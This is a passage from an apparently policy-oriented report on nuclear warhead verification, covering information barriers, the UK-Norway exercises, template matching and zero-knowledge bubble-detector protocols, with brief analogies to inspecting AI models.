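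The experts reviewed the available measurement methods, starting with those the agency already used elsewhere, and concluded that none was safe without a barrier. An early study, *Information barriers in the trilateral initiative*, focused on the goals and problems of such a device and deliberately did not list solutions. Fuller (2012), in *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers*, summarises a February 1999 workshop at Sandia National Laboratory that set out what a barrier for warhead measurements had to do and what its main parts should be.

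The Trilateral experts chose a germanium detector to check for plutonium and measure its isotope ratio. They added a neutron multiplicity counter to measure the plutonium's mass. This counter records how often neutrons arrive in close groups. A plutonium-240 nucleus usually releases several neutrons at once when it splits spontaneously. Other reactions, such as those in plutonium oxide when alpha particles strike oxygen, release them one at a time, so counting the groups distinguishes plutonium-240 fission from these reactions.

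The demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000 showed that this kind of equipment could measure a real pit and keep the data hidden. It did much less to show that a rival could trust the result, because the machine was American and the Russian officials only watched. Visitors who see a green light can't tell whether it reflects a real measurement unless they know what is inside the host's machine.

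The Americans were the visitors in the case of the AVNG, which Russian scientists at Sarov built with American help. Anderson and colleagues call it the Trilateral Initiative's prototype, but work on it continued long after the American and Russian governments ended the Initiative in September 2002. The Sarov laboratory demonstrated it to a joint Russian and American audience in June 2009, using several plutonium sources.

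In its open mode, the AVNG displayed all the detector data, so visitors could watch it measure plutonium whose properties were not secret. In its secure mode, it showed only the lights. The open mode gives an inspector good evidence that the detectors and the calculation work, but much weaker evidence about the secure mode, where a hidden switch of the kind Tolk describes could change the answer.

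The Trilateral experts held nearly 200 meetings but did not fully solve authentication. Their closing summary, which Cliff and colleagues quote, was therefore too optimistic. In it, they said they had found no technical problem that would prevent the agency from carrying out such inspections.

### Whoever handles it last

Both sides have reasons to alter the device. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a host adding an override that turns the light green whatever the detector finds. An inspector might hide an extra sensor in the equipment to collect information about the building, or a circuit that bypasses the part that removes secret data.

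Each side's check of the device is good only until the other side next handles it unobserved, so both want to be the last to check it. Even a thorough examination by the inspector loses most of its value if the host then keeps the device alone overnight before the measurement, but the host has no reason to let the device near a warhead if the inspector keeps it overnight instead. The inspector can't examine it after the measurement, because the device has to stay with the host.

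The Trilateral experts considered two solutions. The IAEA could build the equipment and let the two states review it, but the review might take up to 18 months. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the IAEA would take one away to study and keep the others under seal until it needed them. The experts judged the second option more workable.

American weapons scientists later proposed a fuller version of the second approach. The two sides develop the machine together, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and one or more others to take home and dismantle. The host cannot know in advance which copy will make the measurement. The copies that leave have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

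Some arithmetic shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the host supplies ten copies and has secretly altered *k* of them. The inspector uses one and dismantles one, and dismantling always exposes an alteration. The host gets away with it if the copy in use is altered and the dismantled copy is clean, which has a probability of

(*k*/10) × ((10 − *k*)/9).

If the inspector dismantles one copy, the host's chance of cheating successfully is highest, at 28%, when it alters five copies. It then also has a 50% chance of being exposed by the dismantled copy. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host does best by altering two, which gives it a 13% chance of success and a 53% chance of getting caught. A state that wants the treaty to survive should find these odds unattractive.

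The weak point of random selection is its assumption that dismantling exposes every alteration. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, and a small malicious change to its circuits could escape a skilled examiner. A host confident that its change would go unnoticed could alter every copy. Random selection also cannot expose a mistake in the shared design, since every copy has it. It doesn't protect the chosen copy afterwards either, so both sides have to keep that copy in view or under seals they both trust until the measurement is over.

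### Why Norway helped to build a barrier

A jointly designed machine gives each side less reason to suspect the other of hiding something in it. The United Kingdom and Norway began trying this approach in 2007, in what they describe as the first collaboration in this field between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

The project began in 2005, when the British government said at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that it wanted to explore work on verification with other governments. Norwegian experts then reviewed Britain's work so far. Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation VERTIC was the project's independent observer, quote the reviewers' worry that states without nuclear weapons "might lack trust in the results" even if the technology worked. Most discussion of information barriers had taken place among government scientists in the nuclear-armed states.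 The reviewers wanted other countries to take part early, and asked whether those countries could help make the equipment.

Norway also had its own obligation to pursue disarmament, because the treaty commits all its members to do so, including those with no weapons to dismantle. But the treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so the British could not show Norwegian inspectors a warhead design, even in confidence. A state with no advanced AI models of its own might similarly help check claims about other countries' models, and might have similar reasons to want a say in the design of the test equipment.

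Britain and Norway agreed on one design and built two prototypes, one made by Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) and the other by two Norwegian institutes. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made from standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away and check it. Even after a measurement, the inspector could in principle examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which confined the problem of the last handler to that module.

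The first version tested for cobalt-60, a common radioactive isotope, instead of plutonium. Cobalt-60 was easier to identify because it gives two strong, well-separated gamma-ray peaks, whereas the peaks that distinguish plutonium isotopes lie close together. Using it also kept weapons information out of the project.

### The exercises in Norway

To test the barrier in a setting similar to its intended one, the partners staged the dismantling of a mock nuclear bomb. They reversed their real roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed country called Torland and British staff playing inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The inspectors visited the site in December 2008 to learn its layout and negotiate procedures. They returned in June 2009 to follow the mock bomb, which contained a cobalt-60 source, through several days of dismantling.

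The inspectors were not allowed to watch the bomb being dismantled. They searched the rooms for radioactive material beforehand, sealed possible exits, and checked the people and equipment entering or leaving. After each stage, the barrier measured the container that supposedly held the bomb's core, and it gave a green light all four times. Ordinary radiation detectors, with no barrier, checked that the other containers held nothing radioactive.

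To prevent the hosts from swapping a seal, the inspectors covered each one with glitter set in glue, which forms a pattern that is very hard to copy. They photographed each pattern and later switched rapidly between the old and new pictures, so that any change would appear to blink. This worked well, but applying and checking so many seals took a long time, as did the radiation searches. Some seals began to peel off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts had also covered some of their dismantling tools to hide them from the inspectors, who could not seal them either. A cover might have concealed a container for smuggling material out.

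The hosts had trouble too, because they had too few staff to both escort the inspectors and help with the measurements, and the inspectors were sometimes able to measure things unsupervised. Cliff and colleagues write that, because of misunderstandings, the inspectors took all the measurements themselves, although the plan gave that job to the hosts. This seems to be an overstatement, since a photograph in NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) shows a host operating the barrier while an inspector watches. (NORSAR is one of the Norwegian institutes that took part.) Either way, the hosts lost some control over what the inspectors could measure.

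The inspectors sometimes had mixed motives for their requests. During the first visit, they asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would show they were measuring the bomb and not something else inside it. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

Both teams reported high confidence in the result, but there are several reasons to discount this. The players pretended that the equipment had already been authenticated and certified, which removed the hardest part of the problem. The hosts did not try to cheat, so the exercise did not test whether the inspectors would have noticed. The green light also meant only that the agreed radioactive material was present. Neither the barrier nor the paperwork could prove that the object was the declared type of bomb, a gap that specialists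 call the *initialisation problem*. An AI inspector faces the same problem when a host presents a model and says that it is the one in use.

### A less cooperative host

The partners ran another exercise in December 2010, this time at an AWE site in Britain, with Norway as the inspector. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. NORSAR gives the fullest account of the exercise.

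The Norwegian team expected plans of the building, but the hosts refused to provide any because they treated the layout as part of the site's security. The hosts also limited each visit to four people and 75 minutes, citing explosives and radiation rules. NORSAR notes that the limits were also meant to make the visitors easier to manage. The two sides had not agreed on what counted as "the facility". The inspectors thought their time would start in the room with the container, but the hosts started it at the entrance to the building, and changing into protective clothing used up much of the visit. The Norwegians had also misunderstood what the building was for. They left with little confidence in what they had learned and could not identify the routes someone might use to remove material.

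This exercise included a small trial of random selection, using seals instead of measuring machines. The hosts offered a collection of seals that had never been inside the high-security area. The inspectors chose two sets at random and took one away for destructive testing. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched. The selection went smoothly, but both sides lost sight of the seals at some points before the hosts attached them to the container.

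One trial with a bag of seals is weak evidence about random selection in general, but it does show that the procedure can fail between selection and use. The seals only had to stay in view until they were used in the building. A radiation detector and its electronics are harder to watch and might have to wait for days, so they would probably need a locked store that neither side could open alone.

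According to Plant, Norwegian participants described the 2010 exercise as a turning point because it convinced them that the security restrictions their British colleagues kept mentioning were genuine. That confidence is useful in a joint project, but it does not help an inspector decide whether a particular refusal is honest. A host can use safety rules to protect people, protect secrets or conceal cheating, and the refusal looks the same to the inspector in each case.

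### From cobalt to plutonium

Meanwhile, the partners were adapting the barrier to plutonium. The new version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. This is the inverse of the ratio in the American and Russian systems, so here a high figure indicates weapons-grade material. *NWS and NNWS*, a presentation by a Norwegian participant in May 2011, described this version as nearly complete (Høibråten, 2011).

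Testing and improving the device took another three years. In the autumn of 2012, the team measured real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, present. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of isotope ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tried it on internationally recognised standard samples. The team used these tests to estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail an item in a laboratory. Results are harder to interpret in the field, where the inspector does not know the true isotope ratio.

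The partners also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into the binary instructions that the processor follows, and a corrupt compiler could insert something that is not in the code the inspectors read. Assembly language corresponds much more directly to the processor's instructions, which leaves less room for tampering during translation, but the code is longer and more tedious to check.

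The partners later published the design documents, code and performance data on a website, which let outsiders look for mistakes. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, re-analysed data from the project and reported discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks in the spectrum. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and examined whether other radioactive sources could spoil the result. Their findings were preliminary, but they support the case for publishing a design before anyone relies on it. Publication also helps a cheat study the algorithm, so it is safest when the method still works against an opponent who knows every detail.

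Norway and the United Kingdom call the finished barrier a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. They also describe a 2011 workshop with 12 other states without nuclear weapons and the United States, where participants agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development.

### Simple parts and old chips

If an examiner cannot check everything in a modern computer, the designers can build a simpler device. Anderson and colleagues report that AWE favoured short, purpose-written software that both sides would develop together and, if possible, prove mathematically to be correct. The designers can also buy standard parts without telling the seller what they are for, which leaves the seller little chance to sabotage them for that use.

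AWE was also trying a quite different barrier with the University of Aberdeen, based on an artificial neural network, which learns its rule from examples. The network might improve the measurement by handling messy gamma-ray data well, but it might also make authentication harder, because nobody can check its rule line by line as they could with a short program.

A more radical way to simplify the electronics is to use very old ones. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented a prototype barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The device takes a fairly coarse gamma-ray measurement and compares it with one from a reference item. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. Its makers in the 1970s also had no reason to sabotage it for warhead inspections that nobody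 had planned. Both sides can buy old chips second-hand and compare them.

The prototype shows that a processor this limited can handle the measurement. It does not show that the system would resist a determined state, which might put a newly made chip into an old-looking case or tamper with the detector. The supply of genuine old chips is also finite.

This remedy is of limited use for AI because no processor from 1975 can run a large model. An old chip could still do the last step, comparing a score with a threshold and switching on a light. The inspector could then check that small part of the system completely, but the computers that produced the score would be as hard to authenticate as before.

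### Two verdicts on the British programme

The British Ministry of Defence asked the British Pugwash Group, part of an international network of scientists concerned with weapons and disarmament, to review its national verification programme. The resulting 2012 report by Anderson and colleagues covers work from 2000 to 2011, but not the collaboration with Norway, which the ministry had excluded from the review.

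The reviewers considered the programme well focused, given the political limits on it. They were impressed by its plan for a closed dismantling cell with monitors on every entrance and exit. However, they found the list of published achievements disappointing after more than ten years, even allowing for the small team, which had grown from three full-time staff to seven. They wanted more published research, more contact with universities and more staff with practical experience of running such facilities. They lacked the security clearance to see the internal reports on experiments, so they could not judge the quality of the technical work.

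Their most important criticism concerned the rule that inspectors should learn nothing secret. An American trial in 1967 had suggested that the rule might not be workable. Inspectors examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. With the lowest level of access, they judged fewer than half correctly, while someone who called every object real would have been right 56% of the time. With the highest level of access, they were right about 80% of the time. The trial's final report concluded that high certainty requires a high level of access.

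The British team believed that technology had improved enough since then to make the attempt worthwhile. The reviewers accepted this as a starting point, but proposed that Britain work out the smallest set of disclosures that would give other countries confidence. Their report records AWE's reply to the idea of showing inspectors a few selected parts of the gamma-ray spectrum: "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away." The ministry was more open to using a warhead's whole radiation signature to identify its type, and said it would welcome suggestions for doing this within the NPT.

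Governments later addressed part of the complaint about publication. Britain and Norway released their barrier's full design, and in 2015 Britain and the United States published a report on joint work they had begun in 2000. Plant considers that work far more substantial than Britain's collaboration with Norway. In 2011, for example, Britain and the United States monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon, containing real fissile material and simulated explosives, at Britain's warhead assembly facility.

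Plant concludes that the diplomatic value of the first three years of work with Norway lay "principally in its nature rather than its content". The partners had produced a very simple barrier and two exercises, which he says look modest beside what Britain and the United States did together in the same period. He also argues that the British government had political reasons to publicise research on disarmament while it was renewing its own nuclear weapons. Still, he credits the partners with making such cooperation seem normal. When they began, neither side knew how the other worked, and both faced questions about whether they would breach the NPT.

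Britain and Norway later worked with the United States and Sweden. In October 2017 the four countries held a two-week exercise, LETTERPRESS, at a former nuclear weapons base in England, using real British bomb casings and containers. It was more realistic than the earlier British-Norwegian exercises, and a senior Swedish participant told Plant it had been the most instructive two weeks of their life. When Plant wrote in 2019, the four governments had not published a detailed report on it.

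## Comparing a warhead with a reference warhead

Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that a cheating host who knows the thresholds of an attribute test can work out exactly which substitutions will go undetected. For example, a lump of weapons-grade plutonium weighing a little over 2 kilograms would satisfy the AVNG even if it had never been part of a weapon.

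Template matching makes a fake harder to build. A device measures the radiation from one item that both sides accept as genuine, stores the result as a template (Russian scientists call it a "passport"), and later checks whether other items give the same result. The comparison can use properties that are too secret to serve as attributes, because nobody has to name them or set a threshold for them. The US Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering's *Technology R&D for Arms Control* (2001) calls template matching the only practical method for showing that two weapons are of the same type.

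In exchange, the two sides must keep a template secret for as long as inspections continue, whereas an attribute device can erase its data after every measurement. During that time, the inspector must not read the template and the host must not change it.

### How a template system works

Sandia National Laboratories built the best-known example, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes it in detail. TRIS uses a sodium iodide crystal as its detector, which shows gamma-ray peaks much less sharply than germanium but works at room temperature. The system sorts the gamma rays into 17 broad energy groups, subtracts the background radiation, and stores the 17 remaining counts with an uncertainty for each. (*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues,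 2020) gives the number of groups as 16.) These few counts are enough because the isotopes in a weapon and the materials around them both affect the balance between the groups.

A digital signature protects the template from tampering. The device signs the template with a secret key that it generates from two random numbers, one supplied by the host and one by the inspector. Neither side can calculate the key from its own number, and the key is erased when the power goes off, so neither can forge a template later. Before each comparison, the device checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the template has not changed since the device made it, but does not show that the item measured to make it was a warhead.

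When a new item arrives, TRIS measures it in the same 17 groups and calculates a statistic called the reduced chi-square. If *mᵢ* is the new count in group *i*, *tᵢ* is the template's count and *σᵢ* is the expected error in the difference, its simplest form is

χ² = (1/17) × Σ (*mᵢ* − *tᵢ*)² / *σᵢ*².

If the two measurements differ only by chance, the result should be about 1. TRIS reports a match when the result is below 4, the value it would have if every group were off by two standard errors. A genuine item would score above 4 by chance less than once in a million measurements.

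Two warheads of the same type are never identical, so the designers chose a generous limit and widened the errors to allow for normal variations in isotopes. This tolerance also helps a cheat, since any object whose 17 counts are close enough to the template will pass, whatever it contains. Counting for longer reduces the random error, which makes cheating harder but also makes harmless manufacturing differences more likely to cause a false alarm.

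TRIS records secret data, so it still needs an information barrier, and inspectors have the same reasons to distrust it as any other machine the host supplies. Sandia has revised the hardware twice. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with its secret and public halves in separate enclosures and its circuit boards positioned so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

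### The measurements at Pantex

Workers at the Pantex plant in Texas have used a similar method since 1994 to confirm which pits are in which containers. American scientists tested it for arms control in 1997 with an earlier Sandia system called RIS. In one measurement at Pantex, RIS identified an item in 30 seconds. RIS ran on an ordinary laptop and had no protection against tampering, so the 1997 trial could test whether template matching can identify weapons but not whether a rival could trust the equipment.

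Brookhaven's CIVET and Oak Ridge's NWIS also took part. CIVET used a germanium detector and a computer with no permanent memory, while NWIS measured how neutrons and gamma rays arrive together. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (Barth, 1999), a report for the US Congress, experts tested these technologies on real American weapons and components in late 1997 and early 1999. They concluded that the measurements could tell types of warhead apart and link a type to the components removed from it. That link is useful during dismantlement, when an inspector sees one container enter a closed room and several others leave.

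In *Template Measurement Approach*, a Sandia briefing for a workshop with Chinese experts, Tewell (2014) acknowledges that two weapons of the same type proved very difficult to tell apart. A template can therefore support the claim that an object is a certain type of warhead, but inspectors need tags and seals to know that it is the same warhead they saw last month. Tewell adds that scientists would have to measure many similar and different items to learn how tight the tolerance can be. Distinguishing between two genuine types is also easier than catching a fake that weapon designers have built to imitate one of them.

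### Is the reference genuine?

"You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser says in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), which calls such a reference a "golden warhead". But if the host supplies a fake reference, a device that works correctly will report that all the other fakes match it. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, note that all the declared items could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container.

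This problem hardly arises at Pantex, because trusted American staff can check whether the spectrum makes sense when they create a template. Foreign inspectors cannot see the spectrum, so they need some other reason to trust the reference.

The usual proposal is to take the reference from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses at random. A missile on alert needs a working warhead to deter anyone, and the host doesn't know which missile the inspector will pick. If a tenth of a country's missiles secretly carried fakes, a single random choice would pick a fake 10% of the time. If the inspector chose three missiles and required their warheads to match, the host could pass off a fake as the reference only if all three were fakes, about once in a thousand attempts. To be confident of success, it would have to put fakes on nearly all its missiles and so disarm itself.

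This argument works well for warheads on large deployed forces but is weaker elsewhere. Each type of warhead needs its own reference, and inspectors cannot take one from a missile if the type exists only in storage. They also have to follow the chosen warhead from the missile to the measuring room, because a host that cannot predict the choice may still be able to swap the warhead on the way. They then have to guard either the warhead or its template for years.

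The inspector can also run an attribute test on the reference. Sandia's TRADS, for instance, can check in about ten minutes whether a complete weapon contains at least a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A fake reference would then have to contain a substantial amount of real weapons material, which makes cheating harder but not impossible.

The cryptographic declarations proposed in 2025 could help the inspector choose a warhead at random. The host would commit to a list of its warheads and their locations before the inspector chose one, then reveal only that entry. The list could still be false, though, and the host could swap the warhead without changing its entry.

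### A game with marbles

Glaser worked with the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the plasma physicist Robert Goldston on a way to compare two warheads without recording anything secret. INMM's workshop proceedings, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), include their explanation of the idea using marbles.

Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. Suppose each holds 37. She secretly prepares two buckets with 63 marbles each. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He would have counted 100 whatever number the cups held, so he learns nothing about that number.

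Suppose Alice is lying, and the cups hold 37 and 40. She can prepare one bucket with 63 marbles and another with 60, and both will reach 100 if Bob pairs each bucket with the cup she intended. If he pairs them the other way, he counts 97 and 103. Alice has to fill the buckets before he chooses, so he catches her half the time.

In the 2012 version of the warhead protocol, the host would have put the same large random number into both detectors of a pair and offered ten such pairs. The inspector would have checked nine of them and used the tenth. Each detector's final reading would look random, and only the difference between the two would mean anything. To keep the readings random, Glaser and colleagues needed a hypothetical detector that starts again at zero when it runs out of digits, like a car's odometer. Filling each detector up to a fixed total, as in the game with marbles, is possible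 with detectors already on sale.

### The protocol for warheads

These are *bubble detectors*, tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid on the verge of boiling. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, it can expand into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The bubbles from several exposures simply add up, and there are no electronics to hack. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), set out the procedure:

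1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. Both sides follow it, and the warheads to be tested against it, to the measuring facility in sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a maximum count, *N*max, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing between it and the neutron source.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to measure.
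4. The host, which knows the warhead's design, works out how many bubbles each detector should collect. In private, it preloads pairs of detectors with the number that will be missing, then covers them so that nobody can see inside.
5. For every pair, the inspector chooses which detector to use on the reference and which on the item under test.
6. A machine fires the same number of neutrons through each item.
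7. The two sides count the bubbles. If the items are the same, every detector should hold about *N*max.

The preload is in effect a photographic negative of the warhead, so a genuine warhead produces a uniform grey image. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, the 2014 paper that made the method widely known, used a maximum count of 5,000 in its simulations. The invented numbers below show what would happen behind different parts of a warhead.

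| In front of the detector | Preload | Added by exposure | Average total | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thick part | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | √5,000 ≈ 71 |
| A thin part | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | √5,000 ≈ 71 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | √5,000 ≈ 71 |

The last column matters as much as the total. Neutrons arrive at random, so the number of bubbles a detector collects follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance equals the average. If the average is *n* bubbles, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √*n*. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, and its average is the sum of theirs. The variance is 3,500 + 1,500 = 5,000 behind the thick part and 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000 behind the thin part, so the standard deviation is about 71 whatever the shape of the object.

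This works only if the preload is random too. If the host put exactly 3,500 bubbles in the first detector every time, all the variation would come from the exposure. The spread would be √1,500, or about 39, behind the thick part and √4,000, or about 63, behind the thin part. An inspector who saw enough repetitions could calculate the secret count from the spread. The host can avoid this by preloading the detectors with a neutron source, which automatically produces the right kind of randomness.

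An inspector who knows in advance that the counts will follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5,000 could simulate the results without measuring a warhead, so the results reveal nothing about its design. Philippe, Barak and Glaser's *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* calls a physical proof *perfect zero-knowledge* if every object with the claimed property gives exactly the same distribution of results. If the distributions differ by too little for anyone to tell them apart, the proof is *statistical zero-knowledge*. Real warheads vary slightly from one to the next, so a proof that measures them can meet only the weaker definition.

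### How a cheating host gets caught

Suppose a fake lets through 1,900 counts at a position where the reference lets through 1,500. If both detectors have the correct preload of 3,500, the one behind the fake will finish at about 5,400, more than five standard deviations above the expected 5,000. To hide this, the host must prepare a detector with a false preload of 3,100 for the fake. Both detectors will reach 5,000 if that detector is placed behind the fake, but if it is placed behind the reference, the reference will give 4,600 and the fake 5,400.

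If the inspector assigns a whole set of detectors to each item with one random choice, a cheating host has a 50% chance of going undetected. Over five rounds, each with new preloads and a new random choice, that chance falls to (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the inspector catches a cheating host about 97% of the time.

The host's odds are much worse if the inspector chooses separately for every pair of detectors, as the 2013 procedure allows. If the fake differs noticeably from the reference at ten positions, the host has to be lucky at all ten, and the chance of that in a single round is 1 in 1,024.

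Testing many items together also helps. Philippe and colleagues consider a test of 25 items and one reference. The host prepares 26 negatives, and the inspector shuffles them. A host with one fake escapes detection only if the one false negative is paired with that fake, a 1 in 26 chance, so the host gets caught 96% of the time. But the odds are the same if all 25 items are fakes and only the reference is real, since then the one true negative has to be paired with the reference. A host willing to take the risk would therefore do better to fake the whole batch. A second shuffle would reduce its chance of success to 1 in 676.

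The host could also avoid gambling on the pairing by preloading both detectors with an intermediate count of 3,300. The reference would then finish at 4,800 and the fake at 5,200. Each total is only about 2.8 standard deviations from 5,000, so one detector might not reveal the fake. But because the same discrepancy appears whichever pairing the inspector chooses, more detectors or more rounds would expose it.

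More crudely, the host could fill every detector with 5,000 bubbles beforehand and leave the neutron source off, so that even an empty box would pass. Both sides therefore need their own instruments to confirm that the source has produced the agreed number of neutrons. The host might instead supply detectors that already contain 5,000 bubbles and cannot form any more. After the measurement, the inspector can pick some detectors, have their bubbles compressed back into droplets, and check that the detectors respond to a new exposure.

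A host that cheats also risks revealing part of the warhead's design. When a false preload is used with the wrong item, the detectors show a pattern instead of a uniform grey, and that pattern may contain design information. This risk is a useful deterrent, but it also means the protocol protects only a host that follows it correctly.

### What the simulations could detect

Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of the British Test Object, a set of concentric shells that weapon scientists use to calibrate imaging equipment. It contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. In the simulation, they replaced all the tungsten with lead and used a maximum count of 1,000. They set the test to reject 5% of genuine items, which the inspector would then measure again. At that setting, the test accepted the lead version as genuine less than 1% of the time with only 60 to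 65 detectors.

Detecting smaller changes requires many more neutrons. According to INMM's proceedings, replacing just 7% of the tungsten with lead might require a maximum count of 32,000 for a 95% chance of detection. Halving the random variation, as a share of the total, takes four times as many counts. It is about 3.2% at 1,000 counts, 1.4% at 5,000 and 0.6% at 32,000. In principle, the two sides can make the test as sensitive as they like, but greater sensitivity requires more time and detectors.

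The beam in these simulations had an energy of 14 million electronvolts, at which uranium-235 and uranium-238 undergo fission at similar rates. A host might exploit this by replacing weapons material with a less useful isotope of the same element. To detect such a swap, the team used a second beam at about 300,000 electronvolts, with detectors that respond only above 500,000. These detectors do not register the beam but count the faster neutrons that fission produces inside the object. In a presentation at Los Alamos in March 2015, Glaser and Goldston showed a simulation of this method in which they reduced the share of plutonium-239 in an 8-centimetre plutonium ball from 93.7% to 81.2%. The genuine ball produced almost no image, only an average of about 1,540 counts in each detector, so the preload had to hide that number instead of a shape.

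### The 2016 experiment

A team at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory published the first physical test in 2016. In place of a warhead, it arranged 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium cover. A row of seven bubble detectors, preloaded with the negative of the correct arrangement, stood behind the cubes. The team gave each arrangement ten exposures of about four minutes and added the results to reach a maximum count of about 1,200.

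With the correct arrangement, the counts varied about as much as expected by chance (P = 0.47). Three of the fakes, made by swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one, each produced a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. The result was less clear for the fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one (P = 0.013). An inspector who rejected anything with P below 5% would have caught it, but one who used a 1% limit to protect honest hosts from false alarms would have let it through.

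The experiment showed that preload and exposure add up as the theory requires, even with detectors whose sensitivities differed by a few per cent. The team had to correct for these differences and for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one angle and one beam energy. All five arrangements received the correct preload, so it did not test a dishonest host or the inspector's random choice.

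### Sandia's objections

On 3 September 2014, two years before those results appeared, a panel of specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control examined the protocol at Sandia. Marleau and colleagues report that the panel regarded it as a form of template matching combined with a clever use of last-minute choice. The panel thought this choice could also help with other kinds of detector, because it gives the inspector some confidence even without fully authenticating the equipment. The panel saw no way to avoid needing a genuine reference warhead at every measurement.

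The panel was most concerned about honest mistakes. If the neutron source stopped halfway, the detector behind the thick part in the earlier example would finish at 4,250 (3,500 + 750) and the one behind the thin part at 3,000 (1,000 + 2,000), so the inspector would see an image of the warhead. If the source never started, the inspector would see the entire preload. Placing the warhead slightly to one side would leave bright and dark lines along its internal edges.

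Errors too small to notice in one measurement can become visible in the average of many. Suppose poor alignment always adds 10 counts at one position. Nobody could distinguish this from the normal spread of 71 counts in a single measurement, but after 450 measurements the uncertainty in the average is only 71/√450, or about 3.3, and the extra 10 counts are clearly visible. An inspector who kept records from a long treaty could slowly recover a little of the design.

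Both the panel and the designers suggest mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector could still see that some totals were wrong, but not where they came from. In their 2015 presentation, Glaser and Goldston proposed two further safeguards. In one, someone photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host then checks the detectors in private and, if they are safe to release, hands them over for comparison with the photographs. In the other, the two sides divide the detectors between them, and the host checks its own share before the inspector may read the rest. The host can still block a result it doesn't like under either arrangement, and the panel warned that allowing this would make the inspector's choice less valuable.

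The panel also wanted the inspector to bring an object that should fail the test. Without one, all the tests would pass even if every preload were blank and every container empty. But a failed test exposes the preload, so the panel did not resolve how to show the inspector a failure safely.

It also noted some differences from cryptography. A computer can repeat a challenge thousands of times, while each warhead measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours. A host might sometimes fail a test deliberately to leave its rivals uncertain. A digital zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, because anyone else might suspect that the two sides had staged it, but two governments with a treaty would usually want other countries to believe the result too.

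The detectors themselves might also reveal the preload. In Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, Glaser asked, "Can we distinguish a fresh bubble from a pre-loaded bubble?" If the inspector could, the preload would no longer be secret. Neutrons also make some materials slightly radioactive, and this radioactivity fades with time, so an inspector with the right instrument might be able to tell how much of a detector's exposure was recent. The Princeton team dealt with this by assuming that the inspector is allowed only to count bubbles.

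### Measuring isotopes as well as shape

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), a paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different measurement that is meant to reveal both the geometry and the isotopes of an object. A neutron radiograph mostly shows how strongly the object blocks the beam, so a skilled cheat might try to replace one metal with a suitable thickness of another.

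The method works because each kind of nucleus absorbs gamma rays strongly at a few precise energies. A gamma-ray beam that crosses a warhead is weakened at the energies absorbed by the isotopes inside. The beam then hits a foil, which the host has made from the same isotopes in secret proportions, and a detector measures the gamma rays the foil emits. The reading depends on both the warhead and the foil, so the inspector cannot work out the warhead's contribution. If the reference and the tested item give the same reading with the same foil, they probably contain the same isotopes in the same amounts along the beam's path. The foil does a similar job to the hash function in a digital commitment, but without electronics or software.

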